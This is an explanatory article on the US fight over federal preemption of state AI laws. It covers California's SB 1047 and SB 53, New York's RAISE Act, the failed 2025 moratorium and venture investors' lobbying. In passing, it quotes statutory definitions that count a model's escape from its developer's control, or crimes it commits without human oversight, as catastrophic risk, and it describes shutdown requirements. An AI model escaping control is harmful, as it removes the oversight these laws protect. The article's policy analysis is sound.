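# Venture investors, super PACs and the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

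## Who can regulate AI in the United States, and which state laws are at stake?

Both Congress and the state legislatures can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. Congress has not passed a general law on the companies that train the most capable AI models, but some states have. Since 2024, a group of venture capital investors led by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has tried to stop the states. The investors first opposed a California bill, SB 1047, then backed federal attempts to override state laws. In 2025 they began putting money into elections.

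The legal term for the override is federal preemption. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can use that power to bar states from regulating a subject at all. The investors want preemption because they fear what they call a "patchwork" of differing state laws that one company must obey at once. Whether such a patchwork exists for the largest AI models depends on what the state laws contain, which has changed considerably since the debate began.

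### How Washington can stop a state law

The surest way to preempt state laws is for Congress to pass a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. Courts then refuse to enforce the state laws it covers, and Congress doesn't have to replace them with federal rules. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also barred states from regulating fares and routes. A moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress debated in 2025, would do something similar for a fixed number of years. Preemption can also be partial. A federal "floor" sets a national minimum and leaves stricter state laws in force, while a "ceiling" overrides the stricter laws too. But Congress may not give orders to state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on states legalizing sports betting because a preemption law has to regulate private people and companies. Congress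 can usually meet this requirement by drafting the law carefully.

Washington can also influence state laws by attaching conditions to federal funds. In the 1980s Congress withheld some highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and the Supreme Court allowed it. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations Over State AI*, such a condition must be unambiguous, relate to the purpose of the grant, and leave the state a real choice. The power to set these conditions belongs to Congress. Legal experts told Axios' *AI+ Government* that an administration could therefore conflict with the Constitution if it withheld internet grants to punish states for unrelated AI laws.

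The Trump administration has tried this anyway, with a $42.45 billion broadband program. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, rates the threat to grants as the part of the president's order most likely to change what states do. The threat puts more pressure on small rural states, which need the broadband money, than on California and New York, which can afford to lose it and whose laws the investors object to most.

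Without a new act of Congress, the Justice Department or a company can also ask a federal court to strike down a state law because it conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported in August that the Justice Department had filed in support of a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudify" tools. xAI and the department also sued over Colorado's AI Act, and Colorado replaced the act with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A suit may get results without a judgment, but the timing is weak evidence of that here because Colorado's legislators had already postponed the act once, in 2025.

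An executive order is an instruction from the president to executive branch officials, and it cannot override state law on its own. The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, treaties and federal laws, and a president cannot make a federal law alone. Bullock points out that the order Donald Trump signed in December 2025 does not purport to preempt anything. It directs officials to sue states, look for grants they can withhold and draft a bill for Congress, and each of those efforts has to succeed on its own legal footing. A binding rule from a federal agency can override state law where Congress has given the agency that authority, but Mondaq notes that a policy statement, such as the one the order requested from the Federal Trade Commission, cannot.

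### The dormant Commerce Clause

The constitutional argument that a16z favors rests on the "dormant" Commerce Clause, a doctrine that isn't stated in the Constitution. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts have inferred that it also limits the states even when Congress has not acted, which is why the doctrine is called "dormant." It mainly bars states from favoring their own businesses over those from other states. Courts also occasionally strike down a law that treats both alike if its burden on interstate trade is excessive relative to its benefits.

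That balancing test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its Arizona cantaloupes in the state, although the company already had a packing plant across the border in California. The Supreme Court sided with the grower, holding that an even-handed law stands unless its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The benefit to Arizona was protecting its melon growers' reputation. The Court added that the case did not involve a safety law, and that it had long accepted local safety regulation.

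*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) left the *Pike* test in place but hard to use. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, and nearly all the farms affected were in other states. The producers challenged the law and lost, five votes to four. No justice accepted their broadest theory, that a state law is automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. Three justices thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against the moral wishes of California voters. The other six kept the *Pike* test, but two of them found that the producers had not shown a substantial burden.

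Both sides in the AI dispute quote *Ross* selectively. In a letter of August 2, 2024 to Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) cited the case as one in which a majority had reaffirmed *Pike*. That is right as a count of justices, but the firm did not mention that the challengers lost. It also called the bill's burdens "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil". Bullock relies on Justice Gorsuch's remark that such policy choices usually belong to voters and their representatives, but only two other justices joined that passage.

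Bullock's view of how a court would rule is still more convincing. To win under *Pike*, a16z would have to persuade a judge that a safety law does almost nothing for safety, even though the legislature that passed it thought otherwise. Its argument about costs also looks weak, now that the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Bullock grants that a state would probably lose if it burdened out-of-state developers and spared its own, but even supporters of the commerce argument typically admit that the laws they dislike do not do this.

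### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer), including later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. The law targets "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage,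 in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

California requires each large developer to write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the results, and how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The state sets no safety standard of its own, but a developer violates the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. It may loosen the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which outsiders would otherwise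 not see.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report with each new model and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. It may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers. The section that sets fines, of up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large developers, and only the attorney general can sue under it. A startup that trains a very large model on little revenue therefore has these duties but faces no fine under that section.

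SB 53 also contains two preemption clauses. Under the first, the law does not apply where federal law preempts it. The second voids any city or county rule on the same subject adopted since the start of 2025, evidently because legislators wanted to avoid a patchwork of local rules within California.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, which Alex Bores sponsored in the Assembly. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A state official could therefore ask a court to decide, before or after a release, whether the company's risk was too great.

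Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, gives a more political account, in which pressure from the technology industry conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. Hochul signed the promised amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, which the New York State Senate publishes in full, repeals the 2025 text and replaces it with one that closely resembles SB 53.

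| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the main duties | Companies that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm that counts | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
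| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million per violation |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes | No |
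| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 |

Removing the ban on risky releases matters more than reducing the fines. New York's amended act, like California's law, requires a company to follow the framework it wrote for itself.

New York's switch from a spending test to a revenue test matters particularly to venture investors. Andreessen Horowitz had complained to Wiener that even early-stage AI startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training. The original test would have subjected such a company to every duty in the act, but the amended one exempts it from the heaviest duties and the fines until its revenue is high enough.

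The amendments weakened some parts of the act but expanded others. The act now covers smaller frontier developers, who must publish model reports and disclose incidents. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, that can write further reporting rules. Large developers cannot operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires private companies to list in that statement everyone who owns 5 percent or more, which would include a venture fund with a stake of that size. The penalty is $1,000 for each day the filing is missing.

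The current code, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), still lists an effective date of January 1, 2027, so as of early December 2026 the act's duties have not begun. The state is preparing to enforce them. It opened a registration portal on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement unit a week later. In September, Hochul raised the possibility of also requiring an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

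Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws around the same elements: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. "Patchwork" is a strained description of these laws, because California and New York share most of their definitions word for word, and a company that meets New York's 72-hour reporting deadline will also meet California's 15-day one. The word fits state AI law as a whole better, which also includes measures such as Colorado's rules and Minnesota's nudify ban.

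### The investors and the rules for their election money

Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. It pools other people's money, buys shares in young companies and profits if they grow. The firm told Wiener in its 2024 letter that it had over $35 billion in committed capital and managed investments in nearly 100 AI development firms. Those investments lose value when rules raise the companies' costs or slow their products.

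Y Combinator invests at an earlier stage. It runs short training programs for new startups, and its standard deal gives each one $500,000 for a stake that starts at 7 percent. It holds small stakes in thousands of companies, many of which build products on AI models trained by others, so a law on frontier developers would mostly affect it indirectly. Both firms often speak for "Little Tech", meaning startups that they believe regulation puts at a disadvantage to large companies. Their financial interests do not make their arguments wrong, and Anthropic, the AI developer that has funded the other side, also has a financial interest.

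An individual may give a federal candidate at most $3,500 per election in 2025–26, and companies may give nothing. Donors can get around these limits by giving to a super PAC. Since two court decisions in 2010, super PACs may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions and spend them on advertisements for or against candidates. A super PAC may not give money to a candidate or coordinate its advertising with one. It must name its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own funders secret.

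## What did a16z and Y Combinator object to in SB 1047, and were they right?

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the California Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. The investors began publicly opposing it in June, while it was before the Assembly. Y Combinator sent legislators a letter signed by more than 140 AI startup founders. The founders warned that the bill "could gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent", Geek News Central (2024) reported. a16z published its own open letter. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is".

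Wiener (2024) answered the firms on July 1 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He complained about their letters, podcasts and social media posts, and about a website. a16z's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied on August 2.

Most of this dispute is about what the bill required, so readers can check it against the text, but legislators rewrote large parts of the bill in June and again in August, after a16z's reply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an official analysis, prints the June draft in full. Except on audits, a16z's quotations from the July text closely follow the June draft, so that draft is a good guide to what the two sides were arguing about.

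### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied to "covered models". A model was covered if training it took more than 10^26 FLOP and that computing would cost over $100 million at market prices. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 used roughly a tenth of that much computing. A company could also create a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on new data) with at least 3×10^25 FLOP.

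The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and could not release it if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. The developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state could fine a developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation, or about $10 million for a model just over the threshold, and up to 30 percent for repeat violations. SB 53 has neither the release ban nor the compulsory audits.

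### Prison for perjury

Y Combinator's most alarming claim, that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", was false. The July text of the bill required a senior officer of the company to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company complied with the bill, and to describe the harms its model might cause. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a wrong prediction made in good faith would not be a crime.

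Andreessen Horowitz's objection was narrower than Y Combinator's. Ramaswamy granted that Wiener was "generally correct" about intent, but argued that officers would have to swear to estimates, such as the risk that their own safeguards would fail, and would worry about prosecution if they left something out. He expected their lawyers to tell them to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates less useful to the state. That seems to me a fair criticism of the drafting. But Ramaswamy went too far in suggesting that companies would have to certify the risks before a product went on sale. The June draft required the first certificate within 30 days after release.

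The August amendments replaced the sworn certificate with an unsworn "statement of compliance", which disposed of the objection.

### Whether startups were covered

Wiener insisted that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups", because of the $100 million threshold. a16z called that threshold largely meaningless, since many AI startups, including some in its own portfolio, had raised more than $100 million to train models. But the threshold applied to spending on computing for one model, not to all the money a company had raised. Some of a16z's companies might still have exceeded it, though a company that can spend that much on one model is a startup only by venture investors' definition.

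a16z had a better point about fine-tuning. Wiener wrote several times that only models costing over $100 million were covered, but in July the fine-tuning threshold had no minimum cost attached. The firm then overstated its case by claiming that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way will be subject to the law". The bill placed its duties on the "developer", and a company that fine-tuned a model became its developer only if it passed the computing threshold. Below that, the startup's version was a "covered model derivative", and the duties stayed with the company that had trained the original.

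Suppose a startup spends $2 million on computing to fine-tune an open model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. If the original developer used less than 10^26 FLOP, as was true of every public model in July 2024, the bill does not apply. If the original model is over that threshold, the July text makes the startup a developer once its fine-tuning reaches 3×10^25 FLOP. If 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, $2 million buys 2×10^24 FLOP, one-fifteenth of the fine-tuning threshold. The August amendments set $10 million beside 3×10^25 FLOP, which implies a cheaper rate. At that rate, the startup gets 6×10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the fine-tuning threshold.

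So the July text did not cover this startup at 2024 prices, but it might have later, because computing gets cheaper and the bill let a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, change the fine-tuning threshold starting in 2027. The final text ruled out both possibilities by adding a second condition, that the fine-tuning must cost more than $10 million. The agency in charge could not change the dollar amounts, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, so covering the startup would have required a new law.

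a16z's other evidence that the thresholds would soon catch small companies was poor. It said that at least three existing models already exceeded 3×10^25 FLOP, and named Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4. But that was the threshold for fine-tuning, and the three companies had used the computing for original training, where the threshold was more than three times higher. The bill would have covered none of these models, and none of their makers is small. The firm also cited Moore's law, the tendency of chips to improve steadily. Better chips make computing cheaper, which makes it harder to spend $100 million on 10^26 FLOP.

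### New liability

Y Combinator and a16z warned that SB 1047 would create new liability. Wiener answered that anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer for compensation under tort law. He said the bill added a much narrower liability, under which only the attorney general could sue, and only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed.

a16z was right that the liability was new. The bill created duties that had not existed and a state official who could seek penalties for breaking them. Wiener also made the power sound narrower than it was, because the June draft let the attorney general act on an imminent threat to public safety without waiting for a catastrophe. The firm's account of existing law was weaker. It argued that contracts between developers and users already shield developers from many negligence claims, but the rule it quoted concerns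 "pure economic loss". A contract with a user would do little to protect a developer from the families of people killed in an attack.

This made no difference to most of the founders who signed Y Combinator's letter, since they were not training covered models. The objection described the bill accurately but was misleading about who would be affected.

Ramaswamy also complained that competitors could obtain a company's confidential safety documents through a public records request. The final text exempted the safety protocol and the auditor's report from California's public records law. It also dropped the June draft's explicit mention of court orders to delete a model, although the attorney general could still ask for an injunction.

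### Shutdown and open models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded. Y Combinator therefore warned that the "kill switch" and safety evaluation rules could amount to a ban on open models. Wiener replied that the shutdown requirement applied only to models within the developer's control, and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear".

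The bill's wording on shutdowns was not crystal clear. An amendment of June 5 had excluded models released under an open license, as MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explained at the time. The committee then replaced that wording with a shorter definition, under which a full shutdown meant stopping "a covered model" and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". a16z pointed out that the words about control applied only to the derivatives. It read the sentence carefully but missed another definition in the same draft, which counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative. A downloaded copy was therefore a derivative outside the developer's control, and the shutdown duty did not apply to it. The committee also stated plainly in its analysis that this was the intention. In August legislators added the missing words, so that the definition covered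 only "a covered model controlled by a developer".

Two of a16z's other arguments about shutdown fail. It argued that every model would need a kill switch because nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered, but a company about to spend $100 million on computing will know. It also compared kill switches to back doors that hackers could exploit, but the committee had drafted the definition so that a developer could build the shutdown into the hardware instead of the model.

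The investors' best objection was that the bill made developers of open models responsible for what other people did to them. A developer had to guard against dangerous derivatives as well as a dangerous original, and people who download a model can remove its safeguards. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote. OpenAI had reported that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, but the bill held the original developer responsible until someone had used 3×10^25 FLOP, nearly a third of the computing that made a model covered. The August amendments helped by requiring only reasonable care over derivatives, but a company deciding whether to publish its weights would still have had to consider what strangers might do with them.

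### Vagueness

Y Combinator claimed that courts could apply the bill to "even pedestrian software", such as Google's search algorithm. a16z similarly complained that the bill defined artificial intelligence too broadly. The definition was broad, but developers had duties only for systems that passed the 10^26 FLOP and $100 million thresholds, and ordinary software falls far below both.

The complaint about the safety standard was fairer. The July text required a developer's protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk, and explained the phrase only by saying that it did not mean certainty. The August amendments replaced it with "reasonable care", which judges have applied for generations and which, as Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* points out, is the default standard in common law. The final text also listed factors for a court to consider, including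 how a developer's protocol compared with its competitors'.

In a letter of August 6, the National Venture Capital Association, or NVCA (2024), objected to a different standard, under which developers would have to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a "hazardous capability". By then the bill contained neither phrase. Legislators had struck the first on June 5, as the California Legislature's version of that date shows, and the committee had removed the second later that month.

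a16z also observed that the industry had no agreed tests for auditors to use. The final text did not fix that, and it started compulsory audits in 2026, two years earlier than the June draft.

### Leaving California

Y Combinator told legislators that companies outside California would be free of the bill's burdens, which created a "massive incentive" to leave the state. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. a16z correctly answered that the bill contained no such clause, and the final text did not add one.

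But the bill did not exempt companies outside California either, since it defined a developer as anyone who trained a covered model. a16z inferred an exemption from the legal presumption that a state's laws stop at its borders, and concluded that companies could avoid the bill by leaving California. In the same letter, it argued that the bill would burden interstate commerce heavily enough to be unconstitutional. The two claims seem incompatible, because a law that out-of-state companies can ignore does not burden them much. I think a court would have applied the bill to models offered to Californians, as Wiener said, though legislators could have avoided the argument by stating this in one more sentence.

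Neither side had much evidence for its prediction about whether companies would have left anyway. a16z noted that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023, but this was before the bill existed. Its better example was the European Union, where Apple and Meta had recently held back AI products because of EU rules. This shows that regulation can keep some products out of a place, but not that moving an office helps, because the rules applied to products offered in the EU wherever the company was based. Wiener's evidence was that people had predicted an exodus before, for instance over privacy law, and San Francisco had recovered.

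### The Little Tech argument

Most of these objections rested on the claim that regulation hurts "Little Tech" and protects large companies. Ramaswamy argued that big software companies have "armies of lawyers", while a startup has to pay outside counsel. The economic reasoning is sound, because a fixed cost burdens a small company more than a large one.

However, SB 1047 exempted nearly all small companies, so they would not have borne its costs. NVCA counted over 4,200 California AI startups that had raised $159 billion since 2020, an average of about $38 million each. That is well under half of what a startup would have had to spend on computing alone for a single covered model. The typical startup had surely raised less than the average, because a few enormous investments pull it up.

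The list of opponents in the committee's analysis is also some evidence against the argument that the bill favored incumbents. It includes TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, trade groups whose members include some of the largest technology companies. This evidence is not conclusive, since a large company may oppose a cost even if it would hurt rivals more.

A more modest version of the Little Tech argument is still defensible. Many startups build on open models that large companies release for free. If SB 1047 had made a company like Meta more reluctant to publish its weights, those startups would have lost something valuable, even though the bill imposed no duties on them. Nobody can say how likely that was, because the bill never took effect.

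### The vote and the veto

AI developers disagreed about the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed it in a letter to Wiener, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Anthropic asked for changes in July. After the August amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to TechYes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. The bill would have placed obligations on Anthropic too, but the company already had a safety policy of the kind it required, and a rival without one would have had more to do.

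Some critics had no investments to protect. Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener in August objecting to the bill.

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended version 30 to 9 the next day, according to the article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

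Newsom's main objection, which Foley & Lardner (2024) also highlight, was that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a risky setting, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them.

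Newsom's second reason matches the investors' case. NVCA had asked California to regulate high-risk uses instead of the technology itself, and Newsom shared the investors' worry about slowing innovation. His first reason, that the bill left out small models, is nearly the opposite of a16z and Y Combinator's complaint that it would reach too many small developers. He did not adopt their claims about prison or startup liability. He also rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that California might well need its own rules if Congress did nothing.

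The investors got the veto they wanted, but the veto message is not evidence that their arguments persuaded Governor Newsom. Their lobbying may still have influenced him, since a governor need not list political pressure among his reasons. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts that Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose a framework for frontier models. The following year, Wiener introduced the bill that became SB 53.

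## Why has Congress not overridden state AI laws?

Congress has come close to overriding state AI laws only once. In 2025, the House passed a ban on enforcing them that put no federal rules in their place, but it failed in the Senate because too many Republicans opposed it. Supporters of preemption have needed Democratic votes ever since, and the Democrats willing to negotiate want safety duties for AI developers in return.

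### The ten-year ban

In May 2025, House Republicans included a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI laws in their budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The moratorium would have stopped states and cities from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, general laws that treated AI like any other technology, and provisions with criminal penalties. States could still have prosecuted fraud committed with a chatbot, but Colorado could not have enforced its AI Act. The House passed the bill on May 22 by a single vote.

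The ban was in a budget bill because of the Senate's rules. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, while a budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions out of reconciliation if they are mainly about policy rather than money, as a ban on state laws plainly is. So Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal funds. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, states would have had to pause their AI laws to stay eligible for additional money from BEAD, the federal broadband program. Cruz's version added $500 million that states could spend on AI infrastructure. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted it.

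Senators then disagreed about how much money a state would risk. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording still held $42 billion in broadband money "hostage", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. If she was right, a rural state with few AI laws stood to lose a lot of money.

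Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected that the ban would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy. Her state had also passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some of these laws, unless they placed an undue burden on AI systems. Blackburn abandoned the deal almost at once. She said in a statement that the new wording could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She wanted Congress to pass its own laws on children's safety and online privacy before blocking state laws.

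Blackburn and Cantwell then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on July 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted no.

That count greatly overstates the opposition. Cruz himself urged the Senate to remove the provision and voted to do so. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 Democrats opposed the ban, only four Republicans had to join them to strike it. After Blackburn's deal collapsed, a senator who favored preemption had little reason to cast an unpopular vote for a provision that was going to fail. The vote shows that the ban lacked a majority, but it is weak evidence of how many senators oppose preemption in principle.

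The opposition outside the Senate is better evidence that the ban was in trouble. Inside Privacy counts 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states among the ban's opponents. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress also fought it. Whittaker's *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead* calls preemption the Republican Party's biggest internal divide on technology, because Republican states are writing their own rules and their members of Congress are reluctant to override them.

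### Who lobbied for it

The ban was the top priority of major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and the venture capitalist David Sacks, also supported it.

Andreessen Horowitz also supported the ban, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen had publicly argued against a patchwork of state laws, but this does not show that the firm shaped the text or changed any votes. It is unclear whether Y Combinator lobbied for the ban. Microsoft and Meta, two of the world's largest companies, were prominent supporters and strongly wanted it to pass, which weakens the Little Tech argument. Startups might have benefited too, but the ban was not simply relief for small companies.

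### Would one national rule be better?

Supporters of preemption most often cite the cost of compliance. In a Justice Department memo dated January 9, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the attorney general quoted President Trump's complaint about "50 different regulatory regimes" that are especially hard on startups. If every state defined a covered decision differently and required a different notice to applicants, a startup selling hiring software nationwide would have to pay a lawyer to read every law, however few customers it had in each state.

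The best-known figure for the benefits of preemption comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade group that also opposed SB 1047. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The figure is an economic forecast, not a measure of what companies have spent complying with state laws. A useful measurement would show how much more a company spends to comply with a second and third state's laws after it has complied with the first.

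CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Companies don't have to comply with bills that fail, so the number introduced is a poor measure of the burden on them. Even the number enacted is of little use for judging the burden on frontier developers, because only California had enacted a frontier safety law by then.

Another argument for preemption is that large states end up legislating for everyone. A company is unlikely to build one model for California and another for Ohio, so California's rules spread. Thierer's *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* lists several articles he and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier have written on this theme, including "No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy". This is a reasonable complaint about democracy, since people in Ohio cannot vote in California, but it partly conflicts with the complaint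 about a patchwork of state laws. If SB 53 is becoming a de facto national standard, as Mondaq's *2026 AI Policy and Semiconductor Outlook* suggests, frontier developers already have something close to a single rulebook.

Supporters also argue that state rules will slow American companies in their competition with China. Testing this would require knowing whether a state law had delayed a model, and by how long. The frontier laws of California and New York mainly require companies to publish plans and report incidents, which should delay a company with over $500 million in revenue very little. A state law that banned releases, as the original RAISE Act did, would support this argument better.

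Opponents of the 2025 ban mainly objected that it offered nothing in exchange. The Center for American Progress notes that a moratorium stops states from acting but does not require any federal standard. It accepts that preemption can be appropriate, and cites the Clean Air Act as a model of federal standards that set a baseline. The objection seems to me decisive against a ban with no federal standard. The arguments about cost and about California support having one good rule for the country, which a moratorium would not have provided.

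States have also moved faster than Congress. By June 2026, the only enacted law on Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. Acting quickly can lead to mistakes. Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024, postponed it and then replaced it. But a state can correct such a mistake in two years, whereas a ten-year ban would have prevented it from trying anything else.

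### The defense bill and the executive order

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised after the Senate vote to keep working on preemption. In late 2025, House Republican leaders tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Because this was not a reconciliation bill, they needed 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven Democrats. Congress left preemption out of the bill, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

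On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving BEAD's non-deployment funds, which are for purposes other than building networks. This condition closely resembles Cruz's, which the Senate had removed five months earlier. The Senate's decision makes the order harder to defend in court, since only Congress can set such conditions.

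The task force's first case was against Colorado, whose AI Act was the only state law that the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined two weeks later. The department's complaint relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains, rather than on the patchwork of state laws. Colorado required companies to prevent discrimination by algorithms but made an exception for algorithms meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The frontier laws in California and New York have no such exception, so a victory in Colorado would have done little to threaten them.

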